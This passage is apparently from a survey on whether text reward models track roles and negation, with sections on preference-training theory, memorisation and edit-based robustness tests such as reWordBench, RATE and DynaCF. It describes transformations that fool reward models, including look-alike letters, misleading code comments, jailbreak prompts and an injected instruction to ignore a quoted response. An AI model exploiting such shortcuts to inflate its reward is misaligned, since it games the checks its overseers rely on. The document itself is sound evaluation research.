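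This result looks very different from the near-failure in Denning and colleagues' second experiment, even though both studies used the state at the full stop. The newer models may be better, but their task was also much easier. Every sentence had the same active form, so the subject was always the second word and the object always the last. A vector that recorded only each word's position would be enough to pass. It would not show that "the doctor was accused by the nurse" names the same accuser as "the nurse accused the doctor", which is the kind of link Denning and colleagues' classifier had to make.

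Zhang and McCoy did use a passive in another experiment. The models had to complete "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the" with "linguist". Replacing a hidden state with the corresponding one from a prompt about an actor could change the completion to "actor". States edited according to the formula had almost exactly the same effect as states taken from the actor prompt, so the structure in the formula influences what the models write. But the second sentence already mentions the student, so a model could succeed by naming the only other person, without working out who saw whom.

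### What happens when a prompt contains "not"

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, studied six models that had about 7 billion parameters and no preference training. They wrote 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is", and checked which of two answers, here "frog" or "dog", the model gave a higher probability. The models were right on 92–97% of the prompts without negation but only 45–58% of those with it.

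Yet replacing "indeed" with "not" shifted the odds in the right direction in 95–98% of the pairs. If "frog" is twenty times as likely as "dog" with "indeed" and twice as likely with "not", the model has responded correctly to the negation but still gives the wrong answer. For a reward model to rank two answers to the same prompt correctly, the shift must be large enough to outweigh whatever favours "frog" regardless of the negation.

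The researchers traced how Llama-3.1-8B processes negation through its 32 layers. By layer 4, a simple classifier could use the hidden state at "amphibian" to tell almost perfectly whether the phrase was negated. At that stage the network may only have copied a marker for "not" onto the next phrase. Around layer 14, attention passed something closer to the meaning of the whole phrase to the final token. When the researchers translated the attention output into words, "not gas" yielded "solid" and "not located near the ocean" yielded "inland". They found such words in more than 80% of examples, and signs that the network was suppressing words related to the negated concept in more than 30%. Switching off attention around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy.

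Disabling attention around layer 17 improved accuracy, because attention there promoted answers such as "frog" despite the negation. In all six models, disabling attention from some point in the second half of the network onward raised accuracy on negated prompts to 64–69%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best of all possible starting layers. A reward head normally sits above all these layers, so unless fine-tuning changes them, it receives both the correct signal and the shortcut that promotes answers despite the negation.

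Each prompt contained only one phrase that "not" could apply to, so the experiments don't show that the models would distinguish "safe, not dangerous" from "dangerous, not safe".

Newer models, including commercial ones, also make mistakes with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and negated versions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the original question correctly, it repeated that answer to the negated one in 37–71% of cases. The figure was 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Some of these repeated answers may not reflect a problem with negation, because the negated questions are odd and a model might treat "not" as a typing error.

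In experiments on the internal states of Google's Gemma 3-12B, negation moved the hidden state at the final token in much the same direction whatever the question was about. This shift weakened retrieval of the original answer, such as "Madrid" for a question about Spain, but preserved the information that the answer should be a city. It also promoted a favoured candidate such as "Paris". One attention head that helps retrieve the original answer reduced its attention to words like "Spain" from 36% to 9% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38% to 17% when the model repeated the original. The model repeated the original answer more often when it was confident of that answer, and when that answer was also its favoured candidate.

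The mechanism is therefore present but often too weak. Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma to exaggerate its own response to negation, more strongly where it had been more confident. The share of answers that changed rose from 58% to 97% on the kind of question used in training, and from 47% to 85% on five other benchmarks.

### Comparing the response with the prompt

Even a perfect record of the roles in the final hidden state would not be enough for a correct reward. Let p be +1 if the nurse is the accuser in the prompt and −1 if the doctor is, and let q record the same for the response. The response is correct when p and q are equal. If the hidden state contains p and q as separate numbers, a linear head can only compute

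r = w₁p + w₂q + c.

Whoever made the accusation in the prompt, the response that names the nurse as the accuser then scores 2w₂ more than the one that names the doctor. If w₂ is positive, the reward model ranks the responses correctly for every complaint by a nurse and wrongly for every complaint by a doctor. No choice of weights does better. To rank both kinds of complaint correctly, the head needs the product pq, which is +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, and an earlier layer has to compute it.

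CLIP's inner product multiplies image features by caption features, but the two encoders store the pairing in poorly aligned directions. A text reward model's head, by contrast, cannot multiply features, but the layers below it can, because attention compares tokens of the response with tokens of the prompt. Denning and colleagues' results do not settle whether language models make this comparison for roles, because each model received one sentence at a time. The negation experiments test this more closely, since a good answer depends on how the prompt combines its words. In those experiments, the models computed the right signal, but other influences often outweighed it.

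Even when an earlier layer makes the comparison, length, tone and other features the head has learned to use can outweigh the result in the final score.

The objection therefore refutes the strong form of the analogy, which holds that text reward models must confuse reversed roles because CLIP does. Language models can extract roles and respond to negation, and their architecture allows them to compare a response with its prompt. But a reward model's backbone may extract roles without carrying them to the final state in a usable form, or may carry them too weakly to change a ranking. Whether a given reward model uses role information depends on its preference training, so it has to be tested directly.

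## What preference training teaches and what it leaves unconstrained

A reward model may have little need to track who did what to whom to fit preference data, just as CLIP had little need to use word order to match images with captions. The response people prefer usually differs from the one they reject in length, tone and polish as well as accuracy, so a reward model can often predict the choice without comparing the response with the prompt.

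### A response-only term and a remainder

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, made this idea precise for images. They defined one part of the reward as a picture's average score over all prompts, which reflects qualities such as sharpness and style. They treated the rest as the part that depends on whether the picture matches the prompt. The same split works for text. For a prompt x and a response y,

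r(x, y) = a(y) + m(x, y),

where a(y) is the average of r(x′, y) over prompts x′. The *response-only term* a(y) is the same for every prompt. The remainder m(x, y) measures how far the reward for y under this particular prompt lies above or below that average. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) draws a similar line for text, between the intention behind a prompt and features of a response that have nothing to do with the prompt.

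Whether a summary has the roles right depends on the complaint, so role reversals must affect the remainder of a correct reward. Suppose a summary scores 3 when it reports a complaint correctly and 1 when it reverses the roles. If half of the complaints are by nurses against doctors and half are by doctors against nurses, "The nurse accused the doctor" and "The doctor accused the nurse" both average 2, so the response-only term is the same for both. For either summary, m is +1 when the roles match the complaint and −1 when they are reversed.

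### Why the response alone can decide a pair

On an ordinary preference pair, in which people preferred y₁ to y₂, the loss depends on

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = [a(y₁) − a(y₂)] + [m(x, y₁) − m(x, y₂)].

The loss depends only on the sum of the two brackets. If y₁ is better written and the first bracket equals 3, then even with the second bracket at zero, the reward model assigns the human choice a probability of 95%, and the loss is 0.05.

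Such a pair also teaches the reward model little about the match. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference d has size 1 − σ(d), which is 0.5 when d is 0 and 0.05 when d is 3. Once the response-only term separates the two responses by 3, the gradient for improving the rest of the score is about a tenth of what it was at 0. Su and colleagues point out that prompts written to test composition do not solve this by themselves. The two images also have to be equally attractive.

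The response-only term disappears if a pair has one response and two prompts, a correct one x⁺ and an incorrect one x⁻:

r(x⁺, y) − r(x⁻, y) = [a(y) + m(x⁺, y)] − [a(y) + m(x⁻, y)] = m(x⁺, y) − m(x⁻, y).

A reward model that scored only the response, ignoring the prompt, could only guess on such a pair. Su and colleagues tested image reward models on pairs of this kind, and several scored near chance on some tasks. They then added more such pairs to the training data.

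Even these pairs allow one shortcut, because the remainder can contain a *prompt-only term* b(x), which does not cancel when the prompts differ. A reward model could then penalise odd captions such as "the shirt is wearing the man" without using the picture, as NegCLIP probably did. To remove this shortcut, each prompt must be correct for one response and incorrect for another.

### What the loss does not determine

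Ordinary preference pairs place no constraint on the prompt-only term. Take any reward model r and add a function of the prompt to it, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + g(x). For two responses to the same prompt,

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + g(x) − r(x, y₂) − g(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change any predicted probability or the loss on any pair. Zhao proves this as a general property of the Bradley–Terry model. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) likewise notes that training on pairs gives meaning only to reward differences between responses to the same prompt.

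The two accusations show what this allows. The last column adds 5 to both scores under the doctor's complaint.

| Summary | Nurse's complaint | Doctor's complaint | Doctor's complaint, plus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse accused the doctor | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| The doctor accused the nurse | 1 | 3 | 8 |

With or without the extra 5, the reward model ranks the summaries correctly for both complaints, with a loss of 0.13 each time. But with the extra 5, "The nurse accused the doctor" scores 6 under the complaint it misreports and only 3 under the complaint it reports correctly. A test that compared this summary's scores under the two complaints would count the model as wrong, although the extra 5 doesn't change its training loss.

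Preference training does not determine how one response's scores should compare under two prompts, but it can determine how much the gap between two responses changes from one prompt to the other. In the table, the nurse summary leads by 2 under the nurse's complaint and trails by 2 under the doctor's. That is a change of 4 with or without the shift, and it does not depend on the response-only or prompt-only term. A clean test of the match between prompt and response therefore uses two prompts and two responses, and checks whether the ranking reverses. Su and colleagues' tests of existing reward models kept the image and changed the prompt, so an unconstrained prompt-only term may have contributed to some of the low scores.

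In practice, the level of the scores is not arbitrary. A network computes every score with the same weights, so similar prompts probably get similar shifts. Some developers also add a penalty that keeps scores centred on zero. This limits g(x), but only by convention, since a prompt with two bad responses then gets about the same average score as a prompt with two good ones. Shifting the scores by g(x) doesn't affect best-of-n selection, which compares responses to a single prompt.

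### How little a structure-blind scorer loses

High accuracy on preference pairs can hide a reward model's failure to track who did what to whom. Suppose, using invented figures, that length or polish is enough to decide 95 of 100 pairs, and that the other five differ only in who did what to whom. A model that uses all these differences gets all 100 right. A model that ignores who did what to whom gets the 95 right and guesses on the other five, for an expected accuracy of 97.5%.

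Noisy labels shrink the gap further. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, the expected accuracies become 75% and 73.75%. This difference of 1.25 points is smaller than the sampling error of about 1.4 points for an accuracy measured on 1,000 pairs.

The training loss gives the role pairs more weight than accuracy does. If the structure-blind model separates the 95 easy pairs by a margin of 3, the loss has a slope of 0.05 in the score difference for each of them, compared with 0.5 for each role pair. With correct labels, the five role pairs would then supply 36% of the total gradient on the score differences. This is a reason to expect a large enough reward model to fit them eventually.

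If five of 100 training pairs turn on roles, a reward model can fit them either by learning to compare roles or by memorising the five answers. Both lower the training loss, but only comparing roles helps with new complaints. Label noise makes the comparison harder to learn, because if a quarter of the labels are wrong, about 24 of the 95 easy pairs also look like exceptions to the rule that longer or more polished responses win. The real share of pairs that turn on roles may be higher than 5%, especially in summarisation.

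### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured how much reward models memorise individual preference pairs, and which ones. They used two datasets in which people chatted with language models and judged the responses. PRISM has about 58,000 preference pairs, with responses from 21 models. From the Community Alignment dataset, they used about 137,000 pairs, with all responses from one model.

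For each dataset, the researchers drew 25 random subsets, with each pair appearing in 20 of them, and trained a reward model on each subset. A pair's *counterfactual memorisation* is the average probability that reward models trained on the pair gave to the human choice, minus the average for those trained without it. If the averages are 0.9 and 0.3, the score is 0.6, and the reward models have learned the answer to that pair but no general rule that covers it.

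To find out what these pairs had in common, the researchers annotated every response with 84 features in seven groups:

| Group | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 28 | Dominant emotion |
| Dialogue acts | 23 | Opinion, apology, factual question |
| Particular behaviours | 16 | Compliance, refusal, disclaimer |
| Complexity | 9 | Length, variety of words |
| Politeness | 4 | Degree of politeness |
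| Sycophancy | 3 | Accepting the user's framing |
| Anthropomorphism | 1 | Presenting itself as a living being |

They then trained a small neural network to predict the reward models' performance on each pair. Its inputs were the differences in these features between the chosen and rejected responses, plus information recorded in the datasets, such as who the user was and which model wrote each response. The inputs explained 56% of the variation in performance on PRISM pairs that the reward models had seen in training, and 52% on unseen pairs. For Community Alignment, the figures were 63% and 38%. The inputs also explained 39% and 33% of the variation in memorisation on the two datasets, respectively.

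Verhoeven and colleagues found that having a pair in the training data improved reward models' performance most when the user strongly preferred one response. They call this a misallocation, since a good reward model would use general rules for the obvious cases and memorise only the close calls. In PRISM, the loss probably contributed to this pattern because it required larger score differences where users had stronger preferences. But the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where the reward models were not directly given the strength of preference.

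The reward models also memorised incidental features of how the datasets were collected. In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which model wrote the response. In Community Alignment, the reward models had to memorise the choices of users with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. The researchers found no difference in these users' English or choice of topics that would explain why.

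On unseen pairs, the reward models relied too heavily on simple signs of quality. They did well when people had chosen the longer, more complex or more compliant response, and badly when people had chosen a short answer or a refusal. Training on those exceptions improved performance on them. One would expect this pattern if a reward model learned a shortcut and then memorised the pairs that didn't fit it.

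The evidence for length is not entirely consistent. The complexity features had the second-largest influence on the predictions for unseen PRISM pairs when the network also had the other features, but on their own they explained almost none of the variation in either dataset. These results are all associations, and the study did not alter the length of a response to see whether its score changed. The researchers also trained the reward models for three passes over the data, although validation accuracy peaked after one. The models were small, with a one-billion-parameter backbone, but a smaller set of runs with three billion parameters gave similar results.

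None of the feature groups records who did what to whom or which phrase a negation applies to. The closest feature is a dialogue-act score for negative answers, which identifies the kind of reply that opens the response. The study therefore supports the claim that reward models rely on shortcuts, but does not test whether they also use structure. Sensitivity to roles could explain some of the variation that the features do not, but so could random differences between training runs.

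### How much the prompt matters

If reward models rely mainly on the response-only term, their accuracy should survive the loss of the prompt. Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Context*, tested this with a reward model that they trained from Llama-3.1-8B on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of preferences about helpful and harmless replies. Here the prompt is the whole conversation up to the reply. They deleted it gradually, starting from the beginning:

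| Share of the conversation deleted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
| 50% | 71.9% |
| 90% | 68.5% |
| 97% | 61.8% |

Dou and colleagues concluded that the reward model had learned to rely mostly on the response. But their method deletes the latest question last. The final tenth of a 300-token conversation is 30 tokens, which is enough for a short question, and they also found that the relevant passages tend to come near the end. The small drop in accuracy when 90% of the prompt was deleted therefore shows mainly that earlier turns mattered little. When 97% was deleted, the reward model lost almost half of its advantage over guessing. Still, an accuracy of 61.8% with almost no prompt suggests that the response alone decides a fair number of pairs.

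They also reported that the conversation received little of the reward model's attention, 5–22% depending on the layers. But the response received only 6–20%. Most of the attention went to special tokens at the boundaries of the text. One of these tokens is between the conversation and the response and can carry information from everything before it, so the figures do not establish that the reward model made little use of the prompt.

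In another check, the researchers edited a conversation about plant-based diets so that the final question asked how to reduce one's environmental impact. The same reply, about meal planning, scored 3.06 before the edit and 2.91 after it, when it no longer answered the question. Preference training does not determine how one reply should score under two different prompts, so this case is weak evidence by itself.

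Dou and colleagues' strongest result comes from a test that pairs two responses with two contexts, using data from *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). In one example, a student needs an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response concentrates on nutrition and history, the other on economics, and the better choice depends on whether the essay is for a nutrition class or a business competition. Dou and colleagues' reward model reversed its preference correctly in only 19% of cases and kept favouring the same response in the other 81%. It therefore got about 60% of individual comparisons right, whereas a scorer that saw only the responses would get 50%.

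Other reward models did much better on the same data. Pitis and colleagues found that UltraRM, with 13 billion parameters, was right 77% of the time when the context described a situation like the student's, and 88% when the context stated the important criterion directly. A smaller reward model built on Mistral 7B scored 75% and 87%. Without the context, both were close to 50%. The 81% failure rate is therefore not typical of text reward models, and may reflect the single dataset Dou and colleagues used to train theirs.

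Pitis and colleagues found cases in which the response-only term seemed to outweigh the context. They changed ordinary prompts to ask for bad examples and to tell the scorer to rate poor responses higher. On 1,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, UltraRM still agreed with the original human choice 72% of the time, down from 77%. On another dataset, the same change cut its agreement from 89% to 47%. When the researchers fine-tuned the Mistral reward model on a mixture that included reversed preferences, its accuracy on held-out reversals rose to 96% for situations and 98.5% for criteria. This suggests that the training data had limited the model's use of context more than the architecture had.

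A reward model can still select good responses without the prompt when the response repeats most of the relevant information. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models for mathematics. Using one of them to choose the best of 16 solutions raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 64.4% to 66.5%, or to 66.1% with the question removed from the reward model's input. Replacing the question's numbers with random ones changed the scores more than removing the question did, so the reward model evidently compared the solution with the question when it had one. These models learned from solutions labeled correct or incorrect instead of preference pairs, so their training does constrain how a solution should score under different questions.

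More recent reward models also use the prompt, but unreliably. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) generated four responses to each task in different styles and wrote four prompts that each made a different response the best. A scorer that ignored the prompt would pick the right response 25% of the time and get 50% of pairwise comparisons right. Of 24 reward models, the best picked the right response 49% of the time, and the highest pairwise accuracy was 70%. The prompts asked for things like a precise legal definition or a casual explanation for teenagers, so a reward model could do well by matching the style to the request, without tracking who did what to whom.

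## How to test a reward model with edited inputs

Ordinary preference data can hide an insensitivity to roles, so researchers need test inputs in which only the roles matter. They usually make a small edit to an input, score the edited version and compare the two scores. How to interpret the comparison depends on whether the edit was meant to change the meaning.

### Two different failures

A reward model can fail by giving the same score after an edit that changes the meaning, or a different score after one that only changes the wording. The table illustrates both failures with invented scores from four scorers. The prompt is a complaint in which a nurse accused a doctor. The first two summaries report this correctly, and the last one reverses the roles.

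| Scorer | The nurse accused the doctor | The doctor was accused by the nurse | The doctor accused the nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Uses roles, but penalises the passive | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Adds up content words only | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Adds up all words | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |

The last scorer is a bag of words that gives "was" and "by" a weight of −0.25 each. It has both failures, and it ranks the false summary above the true passive one.

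The scorer that adds up content words passes this paraphrase test because it ignores "was" and "by", but it fails every role reversal. The scorer that penalises the passive fails the paraphrase test and passes the role reversals. A good result on paraphrases is therefore no evidence that a reward model can tell who accused whom.

A similar split occurs in real models. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. Rephrasing a solution or making it wordier changed the reward by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. When the researchers kept the solution but replaced the question with an unrelated one, the reward typically fell by about 0.8 with Skywork's model but mostly stayed the same with Qwen's.

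Qwen's model was trained to find the first wrong step, and a sound solution to a different question may contain none, which partly explains its poor result. But the model also missed many false assumptions that the researchers had inserted into the reasoning, while penalising others heavily. On a test with paraphrases alone, the two models would have scored about the same.

### Swap tests in language inference

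Researchers used role reversal to test language inference models before most reward models existed. Language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). For *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models*, Nie, Wang and Bansal (2018) took 971 sentences from a standard dataset and swapped the subject and object of each to make a second sentence. They then had seven leading models classify how the two sentences in each pair were related.

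The models answered "entailment" for 85–99.7% of the pairs. In a sample of 100 pairs, people answered "entailment" for 2% and "contradiction" for 84%. The same models were right 85–88% of the time on ordinary test data.

In another 1,783 pairs, an adjective moved from one noun to another, as in "a young man greets a woman" and "a man greets a young woman". People labeled 88% of a sample neutral. One model labeled 55% of the pairs "entailment", and the other six gave that label to 82–99.9% of them.

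Training on swaps fixed only the kind of swap in the training data. Training one of the models, ESIM, on subject–object swaps raised its accuracy on new ones from 2% to 99%, but its accuracy on moved adjectives rose only from 5% to 6.5%. Training it on moved adjectives raised its accuracy on those to 99.6% but left its accuracy on subject–object swaps at 1%. So a reward model that passes one kind of swap test after training on similar examples may have learned little about sentence structure in general.

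For this reason, Nie and colleagues also proposed a test without artificial edits. They selected ordinary examples that a bag-of-words model confidently got wrong, since getting these right requires more than knowing which words appear. The same selection would work less well with preference pairs, because preference labels are noisy and many of the pairs where a bag-of-words scorer confidently disagrees with the label would be mislabeled.

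### reWordBench

For reward models, the most thorough test with edits that should not matter is *reWordBench*. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) started from RewardBench, a popular benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. They applied 28 transformations to these inputs:

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 9 | Quotation marks around the text, spaces around punctuation, a meaningless phrase at the end, the prompt in a simple cipher |
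| Naturalistic | 10 | Paraphrase, translation into Spanish and back, typing errors, look-alike letters from other alphabets, one word deleted |
| Domain-specific | 9 | Renamed variables in code, misleading comments, exchanged answer formats in mathematics, jailbreak prompts |

The benchmark checks how a reward model ranks two responses, not their raw scores. Adding ten quotation marks to each side of a response makes it uglier without changing its meaning, so a slightly lower score might be justified. But when both responses have the quotation marks, the better one should still score higher.

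The researchers tested eleven models. Seven were ordinary reward models that output a score, and the other four were language models that name the better of two responses. The table shows accuracy before and after some of the transformations for two ordinary reward models and one language model, Skywork-Critic.

| Transformation | Skywork-Reward 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
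| One word deleted from prompt and response | 91% → 89% | 88% → 86% | 92% → 90% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
| Look-alike letters | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 92% → 59% |
| Better response quoted in the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 91% → 82% | 92% → 83% | 95% → 81% |
| Answer formats exchanged (mathematics) | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 97% → 83% |
| "Bad" after each line of the right code, "good" after each line of the wrong code | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 99% → 42% |

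The ordinary reward model with the highest accuracy on the original inputs no longer ranked first under 18 of the 28 transformations. Scores often changed considerably even where rankings stayed the same.

In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the right solution always puts its answer in a box and the wrong one always puts it under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, Skywork's reward model lost 22 points of accuracy, so it had evidently been using the format as a sign of correctness.

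The paraphrase results are harder to interpret because some of the paraphrases probably changed the meaning. A language model, Llama 3 70B, wrote them, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) checked 210 machine-written paraphrases of instructions for a benchmark of robot reward models in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*. At least one of two annotators found a change of meaning in 25 of them, or 12%. If the rate in reWordBench was similar, part of the drop in accuracy might be a correct response to a changed text. But changes of meaning could hardly explain a drop of 16 points, because few of them would turn the worse response into the better one.

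None of reWordBench's 28 transformations is designed to reverse roles. Wu and colleagues describe the benchmark as a complement to tests that change the meaning, such as Contrast Instructions, which pairs similar instructions that call for different responses. A reward model could pass all of reWordBench and still give both accusations the same score.

### Training that ties paraphrases together

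Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to be less fragile. Their dataset, HelpSteer2, contains human ratings, so they could train the model to predict a rating s directly. They paraphrased each response y to get a second version ỹ and minimised the average of

(r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))².

The second term penalises any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. With α = 10, a difference of 0.5 adds as much to the loss as an error of about 1.6 in predicting the rating. For comparison, the researchers trained a standard model without the penalty.

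| Category | Standard: original → transformed | With penalty: original → transformed |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

With the penalty, the drop in accuracy on transformed inputs was smaller in every category. On hard chat it roughly halved, from 16.6 points to 8.7, but about half of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original inputs. On safety, all of the improvement did, because the model with the penalty was less accurate on the transformed inputs too.

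The drop caused by paraphrases on hard chat barely changed (6.6 points before, 6.4 after), even though the model had trained on paraphrases. Nearly all the improvement came from the other transformations. One of them quotes the better response in the prompt and tells the model to ignore it. This cut the standard model's accuracy from 85.5% to 28.2%, but with α = 10 accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 65.8%. The penalty seems to have made the model more stable in general without helping much with paraphrases on hard chat.

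To test whether this helped in practice, Wu and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses, and also fine-tuned a language model on the responses picked. Language models judged the results, and outputs chosen with the penalised reward model won up to 59% of comparisons against those chosen with the standard one. Because such judges tend to favour longer answers, the researchers repeated the comparison on responses that differed by at most three tokens. The win rates were then 58%, 57% and 52% in three settings. Each figure rests on 100–250 comparisons, so its sampling error is three to five points. The 58% and 57% are therefore modest evidence of a gain, and the 52% is no evidence of one.

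### Could the penalty flatten real differences?

A reward model that gave every response the same score would incur no penalty. The first term of the loss prevents this by training the model to predict the ratings. But if few ratings depend on roles, that term does little to keep the model sensitive to them.

Whether the penalty damages that sensitivity depends on how paraphrases move the hidden state. Suppose the hidden state consists of two numbers and the head has weights w₁ and w₂. Reversing the roles shifts the state by (0, 1), so it changes the score by w₂. Changing to the passive shifts the state by (1, 0.5), so it changes the score by w₁ + 0.5w₂. If the training data contains only this kind of paraphrase, the weights (−0.5, 1) cancel its effect, and reversing the roles still changes the score by 1. If the data also contains synonym swaps, which shift the state by (−1, 0.5), those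 change the score by −w₁ + 0.5w₂. Both paraphrase effects are zero only if both weights are zero, so the penalty pushes w₂ toward zero and makes the score less sensitive to a role reversal.

A real reward model can avoid this conflict because its hidden state has thousands of dimensions and training can also change the layers below the head. A bad paraphrase is a more direct danger. If the paraphrasing model turns "the nurse accused the doctor" into "the doctor accused the nurse", the penalty trains the reward model to score the two alike.

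This effect seems to be unmeasured. Wu and colleagues tested no edits that change meaning. The nearest hint in their results is that the penalty lowered accuracy on unedited inputs in all four categories, by 1.7 to 5.7 points. The model could have lost some real distinctions, or it could have lost shortcuts like the boxed answers, which would be an improvement.

The benchmark by Jeung and colleagues has the same gap. It pairs a fixed video of a robot with different wordings of the goal, and a reward model rates the robot's progress from 1 to 5. One model gave the same video a 1 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and a 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". When the rewordings described the end state instead of the action, or the reverse, general-purpose models gave contradictory ratings (1 or 2 for one wording, 4 or 5 for another) on 16–61% of the videos.

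Training a small model with a penalty on the variance across wordings cut its rate from 20% to 6% and its average error from 1.02 points to 0.37, compared with the same model before any reward training. An existing robot reward model of the same size had a rate of 9% and an error of 0.46, so much of the gain may come from ordinary reward training. The benchmark never changes the goal itself, for example to "place the bowl on the radish". A model that ignored the goal and rated only how purposeful the robot looked would never contradict itself on this benchmark.

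### Rewrites of rewrites

Swapping two nouns is easy to automate, but most edits to longer texts need a language model, which usually changes more than it should. For example, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) noticed that GPT-4o fixes typos even when told to change only one specific attribute. In *RATE*, they developed a correction for these unintended changes.

They demonstrated the problem by testing whether starting with a vowel, which should be irrelevant, affects a film review's score. They added typing errors only to reviews that started with one. One such review, beginning "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" and also fixed the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. Someone who simply compared the scores before and after would conclude that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

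RATE has the language model rewrite the text a second time, to restore the original attribute, and compares the two rewrites with each other. The second rewrite began "It was great to see some of my favorite stars" and also scored −5.6. Both texts now lack the errors, and the estimated effect is zero, as it should be. For a response y that originally has the attribute, the estimate is

r(x, Re(Re(y, without), with)) − r(x, Re(y, without)),

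where Re is the rewriting step, and RATE averages this over many responses. It gives the right average under two assumptions. The accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add to the reward separately, without interacting with the attribute.

With this correction, the estimated effect of length on the scores from several leading reward models was much smaller than in a plain comparison of long and short responses. The longer responses in the test data evidently differed in other ways that raised their scores.

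RATE could measure the effect of a role reversal if the attribute is "names the right accuser", which RATE allows because an attribute may depend on the prompt. A perfect reward model would then show a large effect, and one that ignores roles would show none. The attribute "names the nurse as the accuser" could fail to distinguish the two models. If nurses made half of the complaints, naming the nurse would raise the perfect model's score for half of the summaries and lower it by the same amount for the other half, so its average effect would also be zero.

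### Margin changes and preference flips

An average can also hide changes in individual pairs. *DynaCF*, a training method by Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), examines each preference pair separately. It rewrites the chosen response in ways that should not matter, such as removing formatting or padding. The margin, which is the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, is m before the rewrite and m′ after it. The method records the *margin change* |m − m′| and whether there was a *preference flip*, meaning that m′ is below zero.

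A pair's sensitivity is its average margin change plus a flip penalty multiplied by the share of rewrites that cause a flip. Suppose the margin is 0.4 and two rewrites bring it to 0.3 and −0.1. The average change is 0.3 and half of the rewrites cause a flip, so with a flip penalty of 0.2, the sensitivity is 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4. DynaCF multiplies the pair's training loss by 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, with a minimum weight of 0.1. Pairs that the reward model currently ranks by surface features therefore contribute less to its training.

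This raised a four-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% on the hard part of RM-Bench, where surface style is a poor guide to the better response. Liu and colleagues recomputed the sensitivities throughout training. Computing them only once, before training, produced a worse model than the standard method did, because an untrained reward model has not yet learned the shortcuts.

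The same two measurements would work for role reversals, but the results would be interpreted the opposite way. When an edit changes the meaning of the chosen response, the margin should change a lot, and often the ranking should flip. Both measurements are worth reporting. The margin change can detect weak sensitivity, but it is hard to compare between models because it depends on the scale of the scores. Checking for flips avoids this problem but misses any change too small to reverse the ranking.

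DynaCF does not test edits that reverse roles. It rewrites text using simple rules and checks that the result stays close to the original. Requiring closeness alone would not exclude role reversals, since a reversal can keep every word. If reversals were included, the method would reduce the weight of the pairs on which the reward model had responded correctly to roles.

### Looking inside the reward model

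*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) searches the hidden states for the cause of unwanted flips. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Ideally, each number stands for one recognisable concept.

The study collected cases in which a harmless edit reversed a correct ranking. In some, GPT-4o repeatedly reworded the parts of the responses that most affected the score until the ranking changed. In others, the researchers appended a warning to the better response and praise to the worse one. They then trained a classifier to separate edited pairs from unedited ones. On the reworded responses for one Skywork model, the classifier was right 94.6% of the time with the autoencoder's features and 50.9% with the raw hidden states, no better than guessing.

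The gap is large, but the classifier may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's wording. Rewordings that did not reverse the ranking would be a useful control. The researchers also trained a correction on the same features, and it was much better at undoing the effect of appended phrases than of rewordings. For the same Skywork model, on conversations about harmful requests, it restored 81% of the rankings reversed by appended phrases and 21% of those reversed by rewordings.

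This method detects features that respond when they should not. To find missing sensitivity, one would compare a sentence's features with those of its reversal. If some features differed but the score did not, the reward model would represent the roles without using them in the score. However, the study averages the features over all the tokens of a response, so if each feature depended only on which word was present, the two accusations would have the same averages.

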